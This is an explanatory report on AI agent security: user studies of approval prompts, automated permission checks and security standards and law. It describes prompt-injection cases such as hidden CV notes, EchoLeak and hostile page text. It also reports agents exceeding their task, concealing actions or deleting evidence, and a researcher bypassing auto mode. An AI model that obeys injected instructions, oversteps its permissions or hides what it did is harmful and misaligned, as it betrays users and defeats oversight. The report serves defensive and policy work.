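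The other CHI paper, *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), studies how often an agent should pause for its user. If each step of a task has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-step task has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finishing without an error. Checking every step wastes the user's time, but if the user finds an early mistake only at the end, the agent must redo most of the work. The paper's program picks the checkpoints that minimise the total expected time for checking, finding the first error and redoing the later steps.

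Forty-eight people tested the program by supervising simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checks during the task cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, compared with one check at the end. These checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred checks during the task.

This experiment measured time, which is the wrong measure for an assistant that might send Ruth's lease to a stranger, because nobody can undo that step. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so they can't show whether people would still read the checks after weeks of use. The program also relies on users recognising a wrong result when they check it, but in an earlier trial, eight participants missed an existing error in five of 40 attempts.

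Logs of an agent's steps don't reliably help users either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise an agent that browsed the web and displayed its steps with screenshots. Person and agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong. One participant believed a log entry showing three items in a shopping basket when there were two. In a later study with 12 people, a clearer display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

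### Browser and phishing warnings

Research on older security warnings explains part of this behaviour. Hossain and colleagues summarise three findings: few people read the permission screen when they install an app, many accept a consent dialog because it resembles others they have seen, and the effect of a browser warning depends heavily on its design. The first two probably apply to approval prompts, which also interrupt people with familiar wording while they are trying to do something else.

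Users have more reason to heed browser warnings than approval prompts, however. A phishing warning appears only when the browser has a specific reason to flag the site, and the user can usually avoid the danger by leaving. An approval prompt may appear dozens of times a day for harmless actions, and refusing it holds up work the user asked for.

Phishing advice also tells people to look for signs in the message, such as an unknown sender or an odd web address. The email that misled Ruth's assistant may contain those signs, but she may never open it. She sees an answer in the assistant's usual style. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) add in *Are You Sure?* that people are naturally sceptical of an unsolicited message, but they gave the assistant its task themselves. They therefore tend to ask whether the work is done rather than whether it is safe.

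### Slanted recommendations and false summaries

An attacker can also influence Ruth's own decisions through the assistant's answer, by making a summary leave out the rent increase or by planting a memory that biases a recommendation. The answer need not contain a false statement. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a selection of true facts can change a decision. Ruth can compare a summary with the letter, but she has no single source for checking a slanted recommendation.

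Li and colleagues tested whether people notice such manipulation. They recruited 303 people online, and each person did three of nine tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, the agent ranked job applicants under the influence of a hidden note in a CV. In another, it inflated the price of a competitor's journey to favour one travel company. In a third, an email agent leaked private information in an automatic reply and deleted the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

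With only a general notice at the start, people noticed something in 8.6% of cases and correctly described the attack in 2.7%. With an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious, those rates were 25.0% and 17.2%. The 8.6% seems to be a share of tasks, not of participants as the paper presents it, because 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at least once.

Even these low rates may overstate how often users notice attacks. Li and colleagues counted "unsure" as noticing, and every task contained an attack, so the experiment can't show how often people would suspect an agent that nobody had tampered with. Some attacks may also have left little for the user to see, as in the injection competition, where many successful attacks required the agent to conceal what it had done. In such cases, a low rate reflects missing information as well as inattention.

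Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often checked AI output, and 75.3% felt confident that they could spot problems. Neither answer predicted who would notice an attack. People with IT expertise did no better than the others. With the general notice, they spotted 6.8% of attacks, while the others spotted 9.6%. Dissanayake and colleagues found that skill did help with faulty code, perhaps because a programmer can test code directly.

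The interrupting alert helped most where checking was easy. With the alert, people noticed 50% of the attacks on a web search agent, compared with 9.8% with only the general notice. For the mail agent, the rate rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Li and colleagues give conflicting group sizes. The rates fit the version in which each alert figure comes from about 20 cases, so the exact differences are unreliable. They attribute the difference between the agents to how quickly people can check a search result, whereas judging whether an email is authentic takes work. To check a summary, Ruth would have to read the letter herself, which is the work she gave to the assistant.

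## Interface designs that help users catch manipulation

Users miss dangerous requests partly because of what their screens show them, and designers can change that. For an agent such as Ruth's mail assistant, designers have to decide when to interrupt her, what to show her, what happens if she doesn't answer, and how she can reverse a mistake.

### When to interrupt

Suppose the assistant takes 200 actions in one session. It reads or searches 150 times and makes 26 changes that Ruth could reverse, such as labels and drafts. It also permanently deletes four messages, sends 16 messages to people she already writes to, and sends data to someone new four times.

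| Rule | Prompts | What the assistant does without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 200 | Nothing |
| Ask about every change or message | 50 | Reading and searching |
| Ask about irreversible or outward-facing actions | 24 | The above, plus labels, drafts and other reversible changes |
| Ask only when data goes to someone new | 4 | The above, plus deletions and mail to known contacts |

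If a stranger's hidden instruction caused one of the four messages to new people, Ruth would have to spot it among 200 prompts under the first rule but only four under the last. But the last rule would miss a malicious deletion, or a lease sent to a friend whose account the attacker controls. Asking about irreversible and outward-facing actions covers both cases and adds only 20 prompts, which seems reasonable for an assistant that handles private mail. But the software must classify actions by their effects. EchoLeak sent data out through a request for an image, which a designer could easily have classified as reading.

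Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no approval, because a developer can review the edits later. Most other actions go to auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the agent will ask the user before taking "actions of consequence". AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* gives the example of buying the items in a shopping cart.

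Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked users to approve every action covered by a permission setting, and they couldn't approve anything in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail there without the permission that chat mode required. Michael and Roesner concluded that these products tend to offer either constant prompts or automated decisions that users can barely see or control.

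### Rules that users write in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people could avoid this choice by setting their own rules. In the experiment, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

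One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight necessary actions and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven excessive ones. The remaining participants first set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". The types were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

| | Ask about everything | Model decides when to ask | User sets rules |
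|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Reducing the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people block more, although 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue. People who set rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. Every private-data request in the test was excessive, so "never" would not have blocked any legitimate ones, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". Yan argues that "ask" postpones the decision, so it only looks like a cautious middle setting.

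The experiment can't show why the people with rules approved more. They saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask", so the groups judged different sets of requests. The difference between this group and the group whose prompts a model selected was also no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment had no attacker trying to make the requests look legitimate, because the assistant exceeded its task on its own.

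Users might settle more decisions in advance with narrower rules. Ruth could allow replies to her landlord and still require a prompt for new recipients. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, a system that reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs. Its user study included tasks in which the agent exceeded those limits, but had only 16 participants.

### What an approval prompt should show

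The prompt "Allow send_mail?" gives Ruth little more than the name of a tool. A more useful one would be:

> Send lease.pdf to an address you have never written to? The file contains your signature and bank details. The address came from an email you have not opened.

Ruth could refuse this without investigating anything. The software has to write such a prompt from its own records, because an attacker who has misled the model may also have influenced how the model describes its actions. Those records can include where the address first appeared and how the attachment was made.

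The history matters because several permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent may send files, and the file name looks ordinary, so the user cannot tell from the request alone that the file contains the full rows.

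The Cumulative Consent Ledger, a prototype, records the agent's tool calls and tracks where each file came from. A file made from several sources inherits the history of all of them. Before a consequential action, the prompt shows the user's original restriction verbatim, names the exact file and recipient, and describes the combined effect. In the example, the user sees that the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The prompt links to the recorded steps so that the user can check, but it doesn't label the action as forbidden. If the action changes after approval, the software must check it again.

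The researchers compared four prompts, each with a different group of 20 volunteers. Every volunteer judged six dangerous requests and six harmless ones.

| What the prompt shows | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
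| Those details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, this reorganisation lowered dangerous approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. It made no difference when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, as people approved seven of 30 such requests with the full log and the same number with the ledger.

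Detailed prompts are practical only if they are rare. At 33 seconds each, the 200 prompts in Ruth's session would take nearly two hours. The 24 prompts for irreversible or outward-facing actions would take about 13 minutes, and the four for new recipients would take just over two minutes.

Ruth would probably pay less attention than these volunteers, because half of the requests they saw were dangerous. The descriptions in the experiment were also always accurate. A confident prompt that omitted the lease could mislead her more than a bare one. Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk and call for tests with deliberately wrong descriptions.

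In a separate test without volunteers, the monitoring software caught 107 of 120 dangerous steps. It did less well when attacks were revised to evade it or when its record of the agent's actions was incomplete.

### Plans, sources and sensitive sites

Several other designs exist in products or prototypes, but few have had a test on people under attack.

| Design | Example | Evidence from people under attack |
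|---|---|---|
| Approval of a whole plan | Claude Code; the research tools Magentic-UI and CowPilot | None, though Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions |
| Marked sources | The Cumulative Consent Ledger | Fewer dangerous approvals, but only as one part of a fuller prompt |
| Alerts about suspicious output | The agents in Li and colleagues' experiment | People noticed more attacks than with a general notice, but still missed most of them |
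| Display of hidden text | A proposal | None |
| Signed-out browsing | ChatGPT Atlas | None |
| Supervised mode on sensitive sites | ChatGPT agent | None |

Ruth can approve a plan before the assistant opens any mail, so a stranger's message can't have influenced the plan. Plans also let users correct misunderstandings early. Before their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked eight people to supervise commercial agents, and seven disliked being able to check the result only at the end. But a plan can't show what the assistant's reply will say, and it protects Ruth only if the software makes the agent follow it, as CaMeL does.

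Source marking would help Ruth check a summary by showing which message each statement came from and whether an outsider wrote it. She would still have to open the message to find out that the summary had left out a rent increase. Claude Code has a filter that looks for injected instructions in outside content, but Anthropic designed it to add a warning to the model's context, which helps the model more than the user.

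An interface could also show Ruth text that the model receives but a person wouldn't normally see, such as white letters on a white background. This would have exposed the payment instructions on the fake software page that Zscaler studied. It would not have helped with EchoLeak, whose instructions seemed to be meant for the employee. Ruth might also never open the email where the interface displayed the text.

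OpenAI recommends that Atlas users browse signed out unless the task requires an account. Users can also sign in only to the sites the task needs. A manipulated agent can then access less private data and can't act in the user's name on other sites. Signed-out browsing works well for comparing hotels, but not for Ruth's mail assistant, which has to read her inbox. OpenAI hasn't published measurements of how much this advice reduces successful attacks.

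In a signed-in session, a website treats whatever a browser agent clicks as the user's choice. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) found that in all 73 undefended attack runs, hostile page text led browser agents to authorise access the user hadn't requested. On one model, seven of ten attacks still succeeded when the agent had a written instruction to rely only on the user's task. The website's server provided the reliable defence by comparing each request with what the user's task had named. It rejected the request in all 70 attack runs and accepted it in all 73 runs where the user had asked for the action.

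Hossen's test website required no login or extra confirmation, so a service with stronger checks might have stopped some of the attacks. Still, designers should put important approval prompts where the agent can't click them, for example on the user's phone.

ChatGPT agent's watch mode requires the user to supervise sensitive tasks, and VentureBeat reports that it switches on when the agent enters a sensitive context. The user can also pause the agent or take over its browser. Watch mode directs the user's attention to tasks where a mistake would do the most harm. But Tang and colleagues found that people watching an agent often follow its actions and overlook manipulation elsewhere on the page.

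### Defaults, delays and undo

If Ruth ignores a prompt, the safest default is to leave the message unsent. She may miss a deadline, but a late reply usually does less harm than a stolen lease. When auto mode in Claude Code blocks an action, it tells Claude to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user, or ends the session if there is no user to ask.

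An interface can also delay an action, then carry it out unless the user cancels it. Yan proposes a short countdown or an undo button for reversible actions, but hasn't tested either. Gmail lets people cancel a message for up to 30 seconds after they send it. That helps someone who notices a mistake just after clicking, but Ruth may not look at her assistant's work for hours. An operator could hold mail to new recipients for an hour and notify her, and many legitimate messages could wait that long. But the hold does nothing if the operator tells her only that the assistant has answered her mail.

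Undo works best when the software keeps an earlier version. Ruth can restore a label or recover an archived message, but she can't take back her bank details once a stranger has seen them. According to Anthropic, auto mode checks for a developer's unsaved changes before it allows a command that might discard them.

Users also need to be able to withdraw permissions. Only six of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but reopened sessions still had it.

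### Replacing the user with an automated check

The main argument for automated approval is that people are bad at deciding what to approve, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode beyond programming by making it the default in most Claude apps for subscribers on three of its plans.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the outside content the agent has read, so neither a persuasive excuse nor a hidden instruction can reach the check directly. A fast first stage blocks anything that looks risky, and a slower second stage reviews what the first stage blocked.

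The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. At those rates, Ruth's 200 actions would include 17 false blocks with the first stage alone and about one with both.

The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems.

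An independent test produced much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of the actions that changed something never went through the classifier. Among those it did check, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous tasks on purpose and say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. They ran the test before Anthropic strengthened auto mode, so the current miss rate may be lower. But vague requests such as "deal with my landlord" are common, and the check seems weakest on them.

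Evidence about deliberate attacks is also mixed. The security company Trajectory Labs ran a test for Anthropic in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode's check works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it. Automated review had a clearer effect in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where it cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The testers had developed the attacks on an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to each target. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August 2026 an outside researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of runs.

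An automated check can leave some decisions to the user. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor to block actions automatically, one agent did something unauthorised in six of 120 malicious runs, down from 52, and a second agent did so in seven, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The monitor returns "unknown" when it lacks evidence, and the researchers suggest that it could refer those cases to a person and explain what is missing. The user would then see only a few difficult cases, though nobody has tested whether people judge them well.

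Vendors should also take more responsibility for errors when approval is automated, because they write the criteria, decide how many misses to accept, and may turn the check on by default. When a user has clicked "allow", the vendor can blame the user, though that is unfair if the prompt gave only the name of a tool. Users still have some responsibility under automated approval, because they decide which accounts to connect and can add exceptions.

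Assigning responsibility for an action requires knowing who approved it. In one of Michael and Roesner's tests, Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had selected "Needs approval". They call on vendors to disclose when a model makes such decisions. A log of whether the user, a standing rule or a model approved each action would let Ruth find out how her lease left her account.

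## How test findings enter security standards and law

Vendors can mostly choose whether to keep such a log or test their approval prompts on people. A contract, standard or law can require these measures, but the published documents on AI security vary greatly in how binding they are. Shared vocabularies name and sort attacks, so that companies can tell whether they have seen the same one. Voluntary guidance recommends defences. Technical standards set requirements that an auditor can check, though a company usually adopts them by choice or because a customer insists. Binding law lets a regulator fine a company that doesn't comply.

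Test findings tend to pass through public catalogues, guidance documents, standards and law, roughly in that order. Suppose testers show that a calendar invitation can make an AI assistant email out its user's lease. They publish the attack, and a public catalogue lists it under a name and number. A guidance document then recommends that assistants ignore invitations the user hasn't accepted, and a standards committee makes this a requirement. A law may require only "appropriate" security, but a regulator can use the standard to decide what is appropriate. The process can take years, and much of the original finding may be lost along the way.

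### The OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS

OWASP, a non-profit community of security practitioners, publishes ranked lists of risks that many companies use as a checklist. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP's August 2026 list for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a system more tools or permissions than it needs.

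OWASP (2026) ranked the risks by combining experts' judgement with data on thousands of real incidents. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* reports that practitioners voted prompt injection first, but that it would have fallen out of the top ten on incident records alone. OWASP attributes this gap to years of defensive work that have reduced successful attacks. Poor records could also explain it, since victims may not notice a successful injection. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third with support from both sources, so its rank has a firmer basis than prompt injection's.

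OWASP (2025) published a separate list of risks for AI agents in December 2025, based on input from more than 100 security researchers. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, one entry covers attackers who exploit people's trust in an agent, through deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations, to get approval for unsafe actions. The list also extends least privilege to "least agency", under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as a safe, limited task requires (TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*).

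OWASP's lists have no pass mark, so a buyer who hears that a vendor "covers the OWASP Top 10" learns which subjects the vendor considered but little about the results. In 2026, OWASP also took over the Agent Control Standard, a donated project on enforcing limits while an agent runs. The standard could give auditors something more definite to check.

ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It sorts techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access to a model. Companies contribute findings from their own tests. The security vendor Zenity worked with MITRE to add the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents to ATLAS, drawing on Zenity's attack research and other published work. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists several of them, including poisoning an agent's memory.

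The same update introduced three grades of evidence. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. EchoLeak alone would justify only "demonstrated", because researchers showed that it worked but Microsoft found no victims. The grades help a security team decide what to fix first, but they don't measure how often an attack succeeds.

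MITRE also uses its ATLAS catalogue to study particular products. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous supervision, and looked for techniques that attackers repeatedly depend on. Blocking one of these techniques may stop several attacks. ATLAS had reached version 2026.07 by the summer, and it remains a voluntary reference.

### NIST's drafts and guidance

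NIST's recent documents call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use the term. Vassilev and colleagues released a new draft of their taxonomy under the old title on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against agents and adds an index of them. NIST (2026) intends the taxonomy to inform other standards, which could then cite an attack by its entry instead of describing it again.

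A second NIST project may have more practical force because it builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies already have to apply. A control overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system by specifying which controls apply and how (NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*). NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI, two of which cover single agents and groups of agents. For the mail assistant, an overlay could turn the general rule of least privilege into a requirement for read-only access when Ruth asks for a summary. But when NIST updated its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October, the only draft overlay text it listed was an outline for predictive AI from January.

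NIST's work on agent identity is also unfinished. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes principles that NIST staff and a MITRE colleague published on 27 October. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, separate from the user's. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should be involved when the stakes are higher. The agent should leave a record of its actions that it can't alter.

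Under these principles, Ruth's assistant wouldn't simply use her login, so the mail server could block the assistant from doing something Ruth is allowed to do. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide. The project is part of a wider effort on agents that the government launched in early 2026, whose priorities include promoting industry-led standards, according to ExecutiveGov.

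Guidance on incidents has gaps where attacks and errors overlap. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices, from monitoring agents to sharing information publicly. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed.

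This definition counts an attacker's instruction as an instruction, so National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* concludes that actions caused by prompt injection fall outside it. If a stranger's email makes the assistant send out Ruth's lease, the operator has a conventional cybersecurity incident, but if the assistant does so on its own initiative, the event may be a control incident. The operator often won't know which it was until someone examines the log, so it needs one response plan for both.

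NIST also intends to revise its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction. The plan followed a workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

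### ETSI and ISO standards

ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. It covers an AI system from design to disposal, and a companion document explains how to assess conformity. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so an auditor can fail a company only on the "shall" clauses.

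Several of these clauses require defences that tests support. They require developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and operators to log system and user actions. A developer that sells access to a model must apply controls against attacks made through that access, such as a limit on the query rate. When a developer can't resolve a threat, it must inform operators, who must inform users.

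Other clauses are too general to test as written. The standard requires developers and operators to ensure that a system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it doesn't state which attacks, how many attempts or what counts as withstanding them, and it contains no numerical thresholds. Its introduction mentions indirect prompt injection as a risk, but its requirements don't mention it. The examples in the threat modelling clause are data poisoning, model inversion (inferring private training data from a model's answers) and membership inference. A mail assistant's operator could address all three without doing anything about hostile email. The broader clauses do cover such email, but the auditor has to know to ask about it.

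ETSI recommends human oversight in general ("should"), but a company that relies on oversight to control a risk must ("shall") "design, develop, verify and maintain" technical measures that reduce the risk through that oversight. An operator that depends on approval prompts therefore has to verify them. Given Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, a screenshot of the prompt would be poor evidence that it reduces the risk.

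The testing provisions also mix requirements with recommendations. Developers must test what they release as part of a security assessment, and operators must test before deployment. Using independent testers, sharing results with operators and running a new security test after a major update are only recommended. A company could meet every testing requirement with a single test by its own staff, then change the model without testing it again.

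The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can certify a company against it. A certificate shows that the company has a process for finding and treating risks, but not that its assistant resists a hostile email. ISO/IEC 27090, still a draft in 2025, deals directly with attacks on AI systems, but it is guidance and gives auditors no requirements to certify against.

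### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main security and oversight articles apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used to select job applicants, decide on credit or control critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. An agent that ranks job applicants, like the one Li and colleagues compromised with a note in a CV, would probably count as high-risk, though Ruth's mail assistant probably would not.

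Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but a third party who hides instructions in a CV that the system will read is plainly trying to alter its output. A jailbreak by an authorised user fits the wording less well, because the article refers to unauthorised third parties.

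Article 14 requires systems to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A provider might try to meet that last duty with a training slide or a warning label, but the experiments on users suggest that neither would have much effect. Effective oversight is a higher standard, and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that overseers catch errors, although the Act doesn't specify how many they must catch.

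Neither article applies yet to most of these systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Late standards were a main reason for the delay. Regulators presume that a system complies with the EU AI Act if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. The bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original deadline, and the necessary standards weren't ready when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Their first draft to reach public comment covered quality management. Separate drafts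 cover cybersecurity, robustness and human oversight.

ETSI's standard doesn't fill this gap. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), doesn't link the standard to any directive or regulation, so a company that follows it has good evidence that it took care but isn't automatically presumed to comply with the Act.

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must generally document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, must also evaluate the model, conduct and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information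 duties unless they pose systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine them.

These duties apply only to the model. The developer of the model behind Ruth's assistant may have to test the model with attacks before release, but the Act doesn't require anyone to do the same with the finished assistant, which has access to her inbox and documents.

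### State laws and the White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law, and state laws on large developers focus on catastrophes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, to describe their use of outside assessors, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the theft of even a thousand leases would fall far below the threshold.

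New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to start registering in November 2026, as WXXI News reported. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. California's law makes companies disclose whether they use outside assessors but doesn't require an independent audit. Legislators removed an audit requirement from an earlier version of the bill.

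President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It could still matter if the companies publish what their auditors find. But auditors need criteria to check against, and a promise to have good controls is no easier to check than ETSI's requirement to withstand attacks.

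### Five findings as testable clauses

Two competent auditors who examine the same system should usually reach the same verdict on a testable clause. The clause therefore has to state the version tested, the threat model, the number of attempts and the criterion for success. For each of five findings from attack research, the table gives the nearest existing requirement and a possible clause. The numbers in the clauses are illustrative.

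| Finding | Nearest existing requirement | A clause that a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts succeed | ETSI requires security tests and limits on access to a model's interface, but sets no number of attempts | Report the share of tasks on which an attack succeeds within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. List every task that fails. |
| Static tests age | ETSI recommends a new security test after a major update | Before each major release, testers who know the current defences spend at least 100 hours revising attacks against that release. Report fixed attacks separately. |
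| Attacks transfer between models | ETSI requires companies to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Include attacks that succeeded against at least three other models, one of them the strongest available. Tell affected developers about any new success within 14 days. |
| Users miss dangerous requests | Article 14 requires effective oversight; ETSI requires verification where oversight controls a risk; OWASP's agent list names the threat | Measure the share of dangerous requests that typical users stop while doing other work, with no more than one such request in 50. If it is below 90%, add a check that doesn't depend on the user. |
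| Agents conceal what they did | ETSI requires logs; NIST's principles call for a record that the agent can't alter | Software outside the model records every message, deletion and payment and shows it to the user. In tests, the display includes the action in every case where the agent's answer omits it. |

The clause on concealment would be the easiest to adopt. It concerns whether ordinary software displays a sent message, which a tester can check without inventing a clever attack. Its value is still limited, because Ruth may not read the display.

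Testing the clause on users would cost more because it requires an experiment with people, and a small experiment gives an imprecise result. If 20 people each face one dangerous request and 18 stop it, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 99%. The limit of one dangerous request in 50 keeps the test closer to ordinary use.

Transfer is the hardest to regulate because a developer may refuse to share its successful attacks with a competitor, and a public collection would help criminals. A government institute could hold the collection and run it for everyone. The UK and US institutes already hold the full set from the 2026 injection competition.

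### Whether standards should set numbers

Supporters of numerical thresholds want buyers to be able to compare products. If every vendor had to report results from attacks run under the same conditions, Ruth's operator would have more than advertising to go on when choosing between two models. Numbers also make enforcement easier, because a regulator can show a violation with a measurement instead of arguing with the company's experts about what "appropriate" security means. Companies benefit too, because they know in advance what will pass.

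A numerical limit works only if the clause also specifies how to measure it. With a limit of 10%, the mail assistant in the earlier example of 40 hostile messages would pass if each run counted as an attempt (5%) but fail if each message did (25%).

Opponents argue that any such number soon becomes obsolete. An attack can change in days, but EN 304 223 took about eight months to go from a technical specification in April 2025 to a European standard that December, and its national adoption deadline was in September 2026. Gemini 4 Argon withstood an older model's attacks but not those of a copy of itself, so a certificate based on the older model's attacks would soon have become misleading.

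Thresholds also give companies a reason to tune their products to the test. If the attacks are public, a developer can train on them until its product passes. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked excellent against fixed attacks. Keeping the attacks secret prevents some of this, but companies then can't check whether the test was fair, and the attacks leak as more companies take it.

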